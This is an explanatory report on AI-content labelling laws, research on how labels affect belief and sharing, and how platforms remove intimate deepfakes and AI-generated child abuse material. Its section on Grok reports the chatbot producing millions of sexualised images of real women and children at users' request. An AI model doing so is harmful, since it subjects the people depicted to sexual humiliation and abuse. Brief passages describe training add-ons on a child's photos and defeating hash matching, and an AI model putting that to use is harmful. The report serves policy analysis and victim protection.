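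The amendments also shortened the deadlines for removing unlawful content. A platform now has three hours to comply with an order from a court or the government, down from 36. It has two hours to act on a complaint about intimate imagery, down from 24. *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) notes that the shorter deadlines apply to all content, not just AI-generated posts. The three-hour deadline leaves little time to check whether a video is real, so a platform that fears losing its safe harbour has a strong incentive to remove the video before examining it.

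### California

California's AI Transparency Act has applied to AI companies since 2 August 2026. A company whose generator has more than a million monthly users must add hidden provenance data to pictures, video and audio. It must also offer a free public detector and let users add a visible label. Because the visible label is optional, the man in the example could legally leave it off, and the Act does not require him to declare that the video is AI-generated when he posts it.

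The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) adds duties for large platforms from 1 January 2027. The duties apply to social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services that had more than two million unique monthly users in the preceding year. These platforms must look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. If the data reliably shows that a generative AI system made or substantially altered the content, the platform must tell users and name the system. It must also let users inspect the data, and must not knowingly strip the data from the file if keeping it is technically feasible.

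The network therefore has no duty under the Act to label the mayor video in December 2026, and probably wouldn't have one in January 2027 either. This is because the man's recording has no manifest, and the surviving watermark may follow one company's own design rather than a standards body's specification. The Act doesn't require a platform to run a classifier or ask the uploader.

From January, if the man instead uploads the original file with its manifest intact, the network must find the manifest and show users what it contains. In Indicator's March audit, Instagram, LinkedIn and Pinterest each failed to read some of the metadata that generators attach. Each failure could become a violation if the unread metadata counts as following a widely adopted specification.

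Amendments in September 2025 removed several of the bill's requirements on large platforms, according to an analysis for the state Senate, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). The final bill also omits an earlier version's ban on tools designed mainly to remove hidden provenance data.

Of the four jurisdictions, only California has labelling rules specifically for sites that host downloadable models. From January 2027, a site that offers the source code or weights of a generative AI system to Californians must not knowingly provide a system that fails to add the disclosures required by the Act. If the man had used such a system from a hub, the hub could be in breach even though he and the social network were not.

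It is uncertain how much of a hub's catalogue this covers. A complete image generator clearly falls within the Act's definition of a generative AI system. A LoRA cannot produce a picture without a base model, so a hub could argue that a LoRA is not a system. It is also unclear whether the hub's duty applies when a hobbyist publishes a model with few users. The hobbyist is too small to have duties under the Act, but the wording of the hub's duty has no exception for models from small developers.

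The hidden data must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible, but users who run an open-weight model at home can skip the watermarking step. Courts will therefore have to decide whether such a model "places" the required disclosures. If they decide it does, the hub's duty will do little to stop unmarked output; otherwise, few open-weight image generators could stay on a hub that serves California.

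### Fines and compliance

Penalties can be far larger in the EU than in California. A large platform or AI company in California owes $5,000 for each violation, and each day counts as a new one. A company that failed to offer a detector from 2 August to 5 December 2026 (126 days) would owe $630,000. In the EU, a company with a worldwide turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion for breaching Article 50. The AI Office can also impose daily payments to force a company under its supervision to comply. These can reach 5% of average daily turnover, or about €13.7 million a day for the same company.

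California's clause counting each day as a separate violation does not mention model hubs, so the penalty they face depends on what a court counts as a violation. A hub that knowingly offered 10,000 unmarked systems would owe $50 million if each system counted separately, but $5,000 if the whole catalogue counted as one violation.

Only public authorities can enforce the Californian Act. It creates no private right of action (Morgan Lewis, 2026), so the mayor could not sue under it. In the EU, anyone who believes someone has breached the AI Act can complain to a national authority, which can also investigate on its own initiative.

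The best evidence on compliance concerns AI companies rather than platforms. In the August tests by Indicator and WITNESS, seven companies appeared to lack a public detector. These may not all be violations, because the Californian duty applies only to companies with more than a million monthly users, and generators already on the EU market still had until December to comply with EU rules. The audits of social networks mostly measured whether companies followed their own policies. Kuipers and Indicator studied Western services and TikTok, which does not operate in mainland China, so their results cannot show whether China's stricter rules produce more labels.

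### Objections and replies

In the United States, a law that makes a platform label its users' posts can conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes. One required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, and the judge held that Section 230 overrode it. The other restricted people who distribute such content and required labels on parody, and the judge found that it violated the First Amendment.

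Defenders of the AI Transparency Act can reply that it requires much less. A platform passes on facts that a machine has already attached to the file, and doesn't have to judge whether a post is deceptive. American courts are more willing to uphold a duty to disclose uncontroversial facts, at least in commercial speech, though it is less clear that a social media feed qualifies. The Act's narrowness lets the mayor video through without a label, but it probably also makes the Act easier to defend in court. A rule like India's, which makes platforms check users' statements and label unmarked posts, would be harder to defend.

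Companies also object that the laws will produce too many labels. When Meta signed the EU code, it warned that a growing array of labels could end up "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land (2026). The companies have an interest in lighter rules, but photographers' complaints about Meta's own labels suggest that the problem is real. The EU has tried to reduce the problem by exempting standard editing from the marking duty. The Commission's examples include removing dust spots and deleting backgrounds, which are much like the edits that led to those complaints. The exemption does not stop a network from labelling such pictures.

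Over-labelling is a greater risk where the law makes platforms look for unmarked AI content, because a classifier's false alarms can outnumber its correct labels when AI posts are rare. China's "suspected" notice at least shows viewers that the platform is unsure. In India, a cautious network will label too much, because it can lose its safe harbour for missing a synthetic video, while the amendments set no comparable penalty for labelling a real one.

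Small hosts have a different complaint, which is that California's duty for model hosts applies however few users they have, while its duties for AI companies and social networks apply only above a certain number of users. A university lab that posts a model's weights on its own website could have the same duty as Hugging Face, without the staff to test what it hosts. EU law is more lenient towards small companies, capping their fines at the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover.

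The word "knowingly" is the main protection for small hosts in California, because a host that does not know a model omits the required data is not in breach. This also gives hosts a reason not to test models. The easiest way to comply would be to ask each uploader whether the model adds the data, and to remove the model if they say no. The hub would then again depend on what uploaders choose to disclose.

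## Whether labels change what people believe and share

Labelling laws are based on the assumption that people will treat a picture differently once they know that a model made it. Someone who sees an AI label on the fake video of the mayor might dismiss the accusation of bribery. But they might also accept that the video is synthetic and still suspect the mayor, or send it to friends because it is funny. Researchers have therefore measured recognition, belief, persuasion and sharing separately. They have found that labels help people recognise AI-generated content much more than they change belief, persuasion or sharing.

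### Recognition and belief

In *It Works When It Works*, Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025) put AI labels on political images. Participants thought humans had been less involved in making the labelled images, whether or not AI had made them. The labels did not change how truthful the images seemed or whether participants said they would engage with them.

Most other experiments find that labels reduce belief to some extent. For *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues surveyed 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading, with either no label or one of several. Participants rated how likely they were to share the post and, after an unrelated task, how far they believed its claim. In the first of the two experiments, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14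 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, that would move a typical participant from the 50th to about the 44th percentile of the unlabelled group. The effect could be smaller in a real feed, because even in the survey some people said they had missed the label at first.

All the images in that study were misleading, so it could not show whether labels help people tell true claims from false ones. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Everyone judged 24 posts, which combined true and false claims with real photographs and AI images in equal numbers. One group saw no labels, one saw a label on every AI image, and one saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image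 had a label and 82.1% when it did not. The instructions had already told participants to look for false claims, which left little room for improvement.

The labels also had two unwanted effects. People became less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. The researchers summarised each person's ability to tell true from false as

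d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of true claims that the person accepted, F is the share of false claims that they accepted, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who guesses at random scores zero. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a small difference that only just reached statistical significance. Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut for "false" instead of looking harder at the claim.

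Other studies have found that labels make true content less believable. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labels on AI images reduced belief in political news posts even when the posts were true. For text, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found a similar effect in a probability sample of British adults, which represents the public better than the volunteer panels most of these studies use. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) tested AI disclosure with 433 participants, using science posts written by GPT-4 to imitate those on the Chinese network Weibo. According to The Debrief, disclosure made accurate posts less credible and false ones more credible.

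Some of the loss for true posts is reasonable. A generated picture is not evidence that an event happened, so readers who were relying on it should become less sure. The loss is harder to justify when the picture is only decoration, such as an AI illustration on a health charity's accurate warning. Earlier research on headlines, which Wittenberg and colleagues discuss, suggests that the loss occurs partly because readers assume a labelled story is entirely fabricated by AI.

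### Persuasion after a warning

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some of them that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the bottom of that range, the label would have reduced the average effect by less than a fifth.

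About 95% of participants who saw the AI label believed it, so they had not overlooked it. The result is not necessarily a failure, since readers can judge an argument on its merits whoever wrote it. The study's design also limits how far the result applies, because the researchers chose topics on which few people had firm views, and the word "expert" may have given the AI extra authority. Older participants did react more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

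A video of a fabricated confession, by contrast, has no value as evidence once the viewer knows it is fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 673 participants in total. Two used a video of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. The third used a video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat.

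In the second experiment, 32 of the 37 people who saw the deepfake without a warning (86%) judged Carter guilty because of what was in the video. Among those who first read that this particular video was a deepfake, 16 of 34 (47%) did so. In a control group, where background noise hid the confession, the figure was 5 of 48 (10%). The warning therefore removed about half of the video's influence. For the influencer video, the warning reduced the figure from 88% to 56%.

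Disbelief in the warning cannot fully explain this. In the first experiment, 52 of the warned participants agreed that the video was a deepfake, and 28 of them still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty. A better objection is that Carter is fictional, so some participants may have judged him as they would a character in a crime film, who is guilty in the story even though an actor plays the part. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out. The groups were also small, so the percentages are rough.

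A false deepfake warning can protect a guilty person. When the researchers showed the genuine version of Carter's confession but called it a deepfake, the share of viewers who judged him guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%. A social network's mistaken label could similarly protect an official filmed doing something wrong.

Labels on social networks are also easier to miss than the warnings in these experiments. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* found only a modest effect from a warning that appeared on its own for at least five seconds before the video. A small label on a clip in a busy feed will probably have a smaller effect.

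### Sharing, in surveys and on TikTok

The "AI-generated" label had almost no effect on intended sharing in experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues. The estimates were −0.04 and −0.07 standard deviations, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Gallegos and colleagues also found no significant effect on sharing, but *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labels made people less willing to share. The Dais' *Human or AI* tested Canadians on an imitation Facebook feed. Small labels had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing there, and full-screen labels worked best.

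These are all statements about what people would do. The best evidence on actual behaviour comes from TikTok. In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024) compared posts from before and after TikTok required creators to disclose AI content, and found that disclosure reduced engagement. In additional experiments, they traced the fall to a weaker sense of connection with the creator, partly because viewers thought the creator had made less effort. Concerns about quality or a general dislike of AI did not explain it.

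AI Forensics found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025). The two findings may be compatible, because AI Forensics looked at posts that already ranked highly in search results, where a modest difference could be hard to detect, while Carney and colleagues could compare posts before and after the rule. Neither study assigned labels at random, so other differences between the posts could have affected the results.

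Engagement is also a poor measure of deception. If labels reduce engagement by weakening the bond between a creator and an audience, they should hurt a popular illustrator more than an anonymous account that posts a fake of the mayor, which has no such bond. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) warns that lower engagement could discourage creators from disclosing AI use. A network could learn much more by showing labels to a random half of its users. In January, Deng and Qian (2026) registered a randomised trial of this kind, *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags*, on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site.

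### What happens to unlabelled posts

If a network labels only some AI content, viewers may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect. It resembles the implied truth effect, in which fact-check warnings on some false headlines make the headlines without warnings more believable.

When a network labels AI-generated pictures, viewers have reason to trust unlabelled ones somewhat more. If 100 of every 1,000 pictures are AI-generated and the network labels half of them, 50 of the remaining 950 are AI-generated. The chance that an unlabelled picture is AI-generated is then about 5%, down from 10% without labels. Viewers trust unlabelled pictures too much if they overestimate the share of AI-generated pictures that the network labels, or if they take a missing label to mean that the caption is true.

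*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested how AI labels affect belief among 877 German Instagram users. Each participant saw twelve posts, six of them with AI images, and rated whether the events shown had really happened. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images had labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, an "AI-generated" label lowered an image's rating by 0.091, while seeing labels raised the ratings of unlabelled images by 0.019.

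To see when labelling helps overall, imagine that a viewer scrolls past 100 AI fakes, and treat the rating as the chance that the viewer takes a picture for real. If the network labels a share c of the fakes, the expected number that the viewer believes changes by

100 × [−0.091c + 0.019(1 − c)]

This is zero when c = 0.019 ÷ 0.110, or about 17%. Below that share, labelling makes the viewer believe more fakes. The last column of the table adds 100 real photographs with false captions, which AI labels do not cover, and assumes that each also gains 0.019.

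| Share of AI fakes labelled | Change from labelled fakes | Change from unlabelled fakes | Total for AI fakes | Total with 100 miscaptioned photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.9 | +1.7 | +0.8 | +2.7 |
| 33% | −3.0 | +1.3 | −1.7 | +0.2 |
| 67% | −6.1 | +0.6 | −5.5 | −3.6 |
| 100% | −9.1 | 0 | −9.1 | −7.2 |

Labelling a third of AI content, roughly the share Indicator found labelled in 2025, gives less than a fifth of the benefit of labelling all of it. If miscaptioned photographs are as common as AI fakes, the benefit disappears. If 67% of AI content is labelled, the best score in the March 2026 audit, labels help with or without that many miscaptioned photographs. Labels have to cover about 17% of all deceptive pictures, synthetic or not, before they reduce the number that people believe.

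The confidence interval for the spillover runs from 0.006 to 0.031, which puts the threshold between 6% and 25%. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that the increase was significant for authentic images (0.024) but not for unlabelled AI images (0.011). Using the lower figure for AI fakes brings their threshold down to 11%. The calculation also leaves out honest photographs, for which a rise in trust is a benefit.

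Other studies disagree about whether the implied truth effect exists. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Sanderson and colleagues found a total effect near zero, which they attribute to two opposing influences: a missing label made an AI image seem more authentic, but having seen labels made people more suspicious of images in general. Which influence is stronger may depend on how many labels a feed contains and how well people think the labelling system works. Telling users that many AI images go unlabelled may not be enough to prevent the effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) found that it persisted even after researchers explained the labelling policy.

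### "AI-generated" or "misleading"

The new laws mostly require process labels, which describe how content was made. Harm labels, such as "false" or "misleading", warn that the content may deceive. Wittenberg and colleagues compared the two kinds. In their first experiment, "manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations, about twice as much as "AI-generated". "False" lowered it by 0.23, but the difference from "AI-generated" could be due to chance. The labels that did not mention AI also reduced intended sharing, but "AI-generated" did not.

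In the second experiment, a label that called an image both AI-generated and misleading lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, although the two messages did not reinforce each other. The effects on sharing were weaker than in the first experiment.

Pawelczyk and colleagues found practically no difference between the two labels, with a fall of 0.091 for "AI-generated" and 0.093 for "misleading". But the smaller text under the "misleading" label also stated that AI had generated the media. The experiment therefore shows that adding a warning about deception made little difference, but it did not test a harm label that doesn't mention AI.

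Process labels are easier to apply than harm labels because software can add them from metadata, whereas a harm label requires somebody to decide what is true, which is slow and contentious. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* suggests that legislators often treat the use of AI as a proxy for harm because they don't want to give a few social media companies more control over such decisions.

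The proxy works poorly in two common cases. A process label casts doubt on the charity's accurate warning, and it does nothing about a real photograph of an old riot that somebody presents as yesterday's. A harm label can handle both correctly if the fact-checkers are right. It therefore seems sensible to use process labels for general information and add harm labels to the much smaller number of widely seen posts that fact-checkers have examined.

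### Intimate deepfakes

Both kinds of label are meant for viewers who might be deceived. If everyone who sees the mayor video believes the label and ignores the accusation, the label prevents most of the damage to the mayor. But a fake nude of a student, made without her consent, exposes her to sexual humiliation and harassment even if her classmates know an app made it.

A label could help a woman shown in a fake sexual image a little with someone who would otherwise think it was real, such as an employer. Even then, it may not fully protect her. Many of Clark and Lewandowsky's participants judged a person by a video they knew was fake, although the researchers did not test sexual images.

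The person who posts the picture may not be trying to deceive anyone. He could declare it as AI-generated, satisfy the labelling rules and still do nearly the same harm, because the picture stays online, where other people can copy it and send it to her family.

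## How social networks remove harmful AI-generated content

A student whose classmate has posted a fake nude of her needs the network to delete it, find the other copies and stop people from posting it again. Large networks have a procedure for this, which starts with a report or an automated flag, followed by review, deletion and a check on later uploads. It works much better for pictures that somebody has already identified than for new ones, which generators can produce with little effort.

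### From a report to a deletion

Software that recognises nudity can flag the picture when it is uploaded, but it can't tell whether the student agreed to it. A network that bans all nudity can delete the post anyway. X has expressly allowed consensual adult nudity since 2024, so it depends more on reports from users. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* that this makes NCII harder to police than CSAM, which no network allows in any form.

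After someone reports a post, a moderator or a program decides which of the network's rules it might break. The choice matters because a rule on nudity may cover only what the picture shows, while a rule on sexual exploitation can also depend on whether the person shown consented. If the network finds a violation, it deletes the post and may suspend the account. It can then add the picture's hash to the list it checks later uploads against.

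An exact hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so networks also use perceptual hashes, which summarise how a picture looks. A simple version shrinks the picture to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares and writes a 1 for each square brighter than average and a 0 for the rest, giving 64 bits. Saving the picture at lower quality might change three or four of those bits, whereas two unrelated pictures differ in about 32 on average. A network that accepts up to eight differences as a match would catch the resaved copy and rarely confuse it with a different picture.

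A second fake of the same student, in another pose and another room, won't match the hash of the first, because the face fills only a few of the 64 squares even if it is identical. The classmate can get around the list by generating another image, which somebody then has to find and report too.

For years, networks have checked each upload against hash lists of CSAM before the post becomes public. The StopNCII service lets adults compute hashes of their own intimate pictures and share only the hashes with participating companies. Not every network matches copies reliably. Before their main experiment, Li, Zhang and colleagues posted the same nude image twice on X and reported one copy. The other copy stayed up, even when the same account had posted both.

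### New abuse images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM and gets it removed, reports in *Harm without limits* (2026) that its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in all of 2024. The analysts put 65% of the AI videos in Category A, the most extreme class, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI.

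AI material is still a small share of all the CSAM the charity deals with. The figures count only what analysts found and assessed, so they are a minimum. The rise from 13 videos to more than 3,000 is too large to be mainly the result of changes in where people looked or what they reported, though these could explain some of it. Video generators improved greatly over the same period.

Social networks can use hash matching to detect images that analysts have already assessed, but not newly generated ones. According to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), an offender can train a LoRA, a small add-on to an image model, on 20 to 30 pictures of a particular child in as little as 15 minutes, and can then generate unlimited new images. Removing those images from a social network does not affect the model that produced them. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 models on a single dark web forum,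 including likenesses of known abuse victims and child actors.

Classifiers can help with unknown CSAM, because the software only has to recognise that a picture shows the sexual abuse of a child. With adults, it would also have to judge consent. To avoid that judgement, WITNESS has proposed that networks presume realistic AI-generated sexual images of identifiable people are non-consensual unless someone shows otherwise. A network could then act on a new fake without waiting for the victim to find it. However, people who make synthetic sexual images of themselves, including sex workers who use AI to hide their identity, would have to prove their consent.

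### How long victims wait

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested X's reporting system in 2024. They generated nude pictures of five women who do not exist and used face recognition software to check that the faces matched no real person. They then posted 50 copies from ten new accounts. They reported 25 posts under X's policy on non-consensual nudity and the other 25 as copyright infringements under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that makes platforms remove infringing copies promptly.

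X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, taking 20.3 hours on average, and temporarily banned the accounts that had posted them. Over the next three weeks, it removed none of the 25 pictures reported as non-consensual nudity, and the accounts that had posted those faced no consequences.

X handled the copyright reports in batches, removing all the pictures of one woman within minutes of each other, so the 25 reports may amount to only about five independent decisions. The posts also had about eight views each, and a network might reasonably deal with popular posts first. Still, X removed all 25 posts reported for copyright and none of the other 25. That difference is hard to explain by chance or low priority, since the copyright posts had just as few views.

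Copyright is a poor substitute for a privacy rule. It belongs to whoever took the photograph, so it helps a woman with her own selfies but not with pictures that someone else took. To file a copyright complaint with X, she must also give her full name and street address, which X passes on to the person who posted the picture.

Delay matters because a post gets most of its views soon after it goes up. If, for illustration, the number of new views halves every 12 hours, removing a post after t hours prevents a share 2^(−t/12) of its total views: 71% after 6 hours, 25% after 24 hours and 6% after 48 hours. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a year of removal records for five large platforms, taken from the EU's public database, to simulate how illegal posts spread. In the simulation, removal within hours substantially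 reduced exposure, but removal after the delays found in the records did not.

Deleting a picture late still helps the person in it. Total views are a crude measure of the harm to her, because one of the last viewers may be an employer or a relative, and people can copy the picture for as long as it stays up.

In 2024 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, considered two AI-generated nudes of public figures. Meta had automatically removed one, resembling an American woman, because it was already in the company's bank of known images. A user reported the other, resembling an Indian woman, but nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so the system closed it and the image stayed on Instagram. The Board found that removal was the only effective protection in such cases and that a label would not be enough.

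A similar case in 2026 involved a woman who was not a public figure. Public comments on the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026) describe several days without human review, and one commenter objected that getting a review should not require contact with the Board. WITNESS wrote that Meta's experts had assessed the video under its nudity policy, which does not address consent, and that Meta had refused the Board's 2024 request to move its ban on sexualised fakes into the policy on adult sexual exploitation. WITNESS is an advocate in the dispute, though it quotes Meta's published replies. The Board took 131 days from selecting the case to publishing its decision on 23 June, so although it can change a rule for future victims, it can't offer fast removal.

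Some of the delay comes before anyone reports the content. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Li, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 13 victim-survivors, who found the reporting systems opaque and ineffective. Qiwei Li, the lead author of both studies, told Hindi for *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (2026) that survivors have to search for their own abuse, document it, report it and start again when it reappears elsewhere.

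### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

American platforms now have a legal deadline for removing intimate images, as well as for removing copyright infringements. The criminal provisions of the US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) took effect on 19 May 2025, and platforms have had to follow its removal provisions since 19 May 2026.

The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of a real person without consent. If the person is an adult, the publication must also be intended to cause harm or actually cause it. The maximum prison sentence is two years for images of adults and three years for images of minors. The Act calls an AI-made image a "digital forgery" if a reasonable person, looking at it as a whole, could not distinguish it from an authentic picture. A defendant might therefore argue that an image with a prominent AI label falls outside this definition.

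Under the removal part, the student or someone she authorises sends the network a written request containing:

- a signature
- enough information to find the picture
- a statement that she believes in good faith that it is non-consensual
- her contact details.

The network must delete the picture as soon as possible, and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies", which hash matching does well. A new fake of the same student is not an identical copy, so she has to send another request, which starts a new 48-hour deadline.

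The removal duty covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry material from their users, as well as sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. Broadband providers, e-mail and sites that choose their own content are exempt. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the removal rules, applies them to both real and fake images, although the rules do not use the term "digital forgery". The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) lists a maximum penalty of $53,088 per violation. A network that ignored 25 valid requests could owe about $1.3 million if each request counted as one violation.

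Before the deadline, the FTC sent reminders to large companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). It then warned twelve companies with nudify tools by letter that they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal. In its letters, the FTC also recommended giving each request a tracking number and putting a removal link next to the image, according to The Record. In September the agency was still inviting complaints about platforms that miss the deadline.

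In June 2026, the Justice Department went further against dedicated sites by seizing domains that had published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). The anti-exploitation group NCOSE, in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), called these the first domain seizures under the Take It Down Act.

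Networks appear to have set up the required forms. Indicator checked 16 platforms for *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* in the week before the deadline, and found a way to report a fake nude on all except Apple's App Store. Several forms were hard to find, and Bluesky's required an account, which a victim may not have. Indicator did not measure removal times. Repeating the 2024 experiment on X, with requests under the new Act in place of the nudity reports, would show whether the deadline has made much difference.

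### False reports and encrypted messages

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the Take It Down Act encourages platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". A network risks a penalty if it leaves up an image after a valid removal request, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith. If a moderator thinks a request has only a 10% chance of being valid, ignoring it carries an expected penalty of up to about $5,300, while deleting the image costs almost nothing. President Trump told Congress in 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too". Pfefferkorn expects people to use false reports against trans people, sex workers and political speech.

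Copyright law offers some protection against false removal requests, because the person who posted the material can contest a removal and sue over a knowingly false claim. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no equivalent procedure and no penalty of its own for false requests.

The 2024 experiment on X supports both Pfefferkorn's concern and the case for a deadline. All 25 copyright claims came from fictitious women with randomly generated addresses, and X accepted every one. X required a properly worded legal statement, and in the pretests it asked for more information when the statement was too short, but it seems not to have checked whether the statement was true.

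Defenders of the Act can reply that it covers only intimate images, so a network can quickly reject a request against an ordinary political video. The violation is a failure to "reasonably comply", which leaves room for honest mistakes, and the immunity applies only where unlawful publication is apparent from the facts. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law*, an article in Tech Policy Press, also describes wide latitude in what counts as compliance, but raises the concern that companies will use it to do the bare minimum. These replies are stronger for political speech than for sex workers, whose lawful pictures look just like the ones the Act is meant to remove.

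Outsiders can't yet measure the size of the problem. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* therefore asks companies to include these requests in their transparency reports. Figures on how many requests a network receives and rejects, and how many decisions it later reverses, would show whether it examines the requests at all. Pfefferkorn also expects uneven enforcement, with little pressure on companies close to the administration, particularly X.

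Another objection concerns encrypted messaging. The Act's definition of a platform includes forums for "messages", and the FTC says that messaging apps are covered. The Act exempts e-mail but not end-to-end encrypted services, where only the sender and the recipients can read a message. A company can't search for copies of a picture if it has no way to see what its users send. Critics fear that the law will push such companies to weaken their encryption or to scan pictures on users' phones before they are sent.

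These companies have a fair defence under the text of the Act. They have to make only "reasonable" efforts, and only for "known" copies, and a company that cannot read messages does not know of the copies in them. They might also argue that a private messenger is not primarily a forum. When a recipient reports a message and includes the decrypted picture, the company can still act against the sender's account. Until the FTC or a court rules on the question, though, companies can't be sure that this is enough. If encryption is left alone, fakes shared in a private group stay there, often without the victim ever seeing them.

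### Grok on X

All these procedures assume that the harmful picture comes from outside the network, but in the winter of 2025–26 X supplied the pictures itself. Both X and Grok belonged to xAI. On 29 December, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs with Grok, and the results appeared publicly on X. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* describes people using the feature to remove clothes, add bikinis and put people into sexual positions.

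The New York Times (2026) found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that 41% of them, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 9 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the CCDH counted 12,995 of them as sexualised. The same share of the 4.6 million images that Grok made in that period would be about 3 million, including images of men and children.

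The estimates differ partly because they count different things. They average about 8,300 and 11,400 images an hour, both above the peak of 7,751 an hour in an earlier count, so none of these numbers is precise. CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on about 100 pictures in its sample. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 18,000 to 28,000, and classification mistakes could add to that uncertainty. "Sexualised" also covers more than nudity. The totals don't show how many of the people pictured had consented, but even a small fraction of 1.8 million would mean a very large number of victims.

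X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, 16 days after the launch. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted reports that the separate Grok app still undressed people in photographs afterwards. CCDH's sample ended on the day of the first restriction, so it can't show how much either change reduced the output.

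The TAKE IT DOWN Act's compliance deadline was still four months away, and the Act would not have helped much. At CCDH's average of 190 sexualised images a minute, Grok would have produced about 547,000 more in the 48 hours the Act gives a network to respond to a single removal request. The Act would also not have covered many of the images. Its definition of an intimate image, taken from an earlier federal law, requires uncovered genitals or female nipples, sexual fluids or sexual conduct, so an image that only shows a woman in a bikini would not qualify.

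X was unusually well placed to stop the abuse at the source. It could refuse a request before an image was generated, and it had the original photograph, the instruction, the result and the account that made the request, whereas some networks receive only the finished picture. Applied Social Media Lab (2026), a Harvard group, concluded that building the tool into the network's interface enabled both the creation and the spread of NCII at scale. When the generator and the network are separate companies, the network can at least object to what the generator produces, but here the same company had a commercial interest in the feature and decided whether to restrict it.

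Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States soon opened investigations into whether the images broke their laws, and campaigners asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. People shown in the images sued xAI. Techdirt reported in July that xAI had sued a user, and that police had arrested several people for making CSAM with Grok, in some cases after reports from X itself. The records that helped identify these users could also have been used to prevent the images.

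### Impersonation scams in advertising

Fake endorsements also spread through social networks. A scammer copies the face and voice of a well-known investor or doctor, makes a video of the copy recommending a fund or a cure, and pays a network to show it as an advertisement. Hash matching has the same weakness here as with intimate images, because the scammer can generate a new version for every campaign.

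A network is better placed to stop an advertisement than an ordinary post, because it can review the advertisement before publication, receives money from an identifiable account, and can demand proof of who is behind that account. Even so, advertisements for forbidden products get through. WITNESS told the Oversight Board about a June 2025 CBS News investigation that found hundreds of advertisements for nudify apps on Meta's platforms. Meta removed them only after publication.

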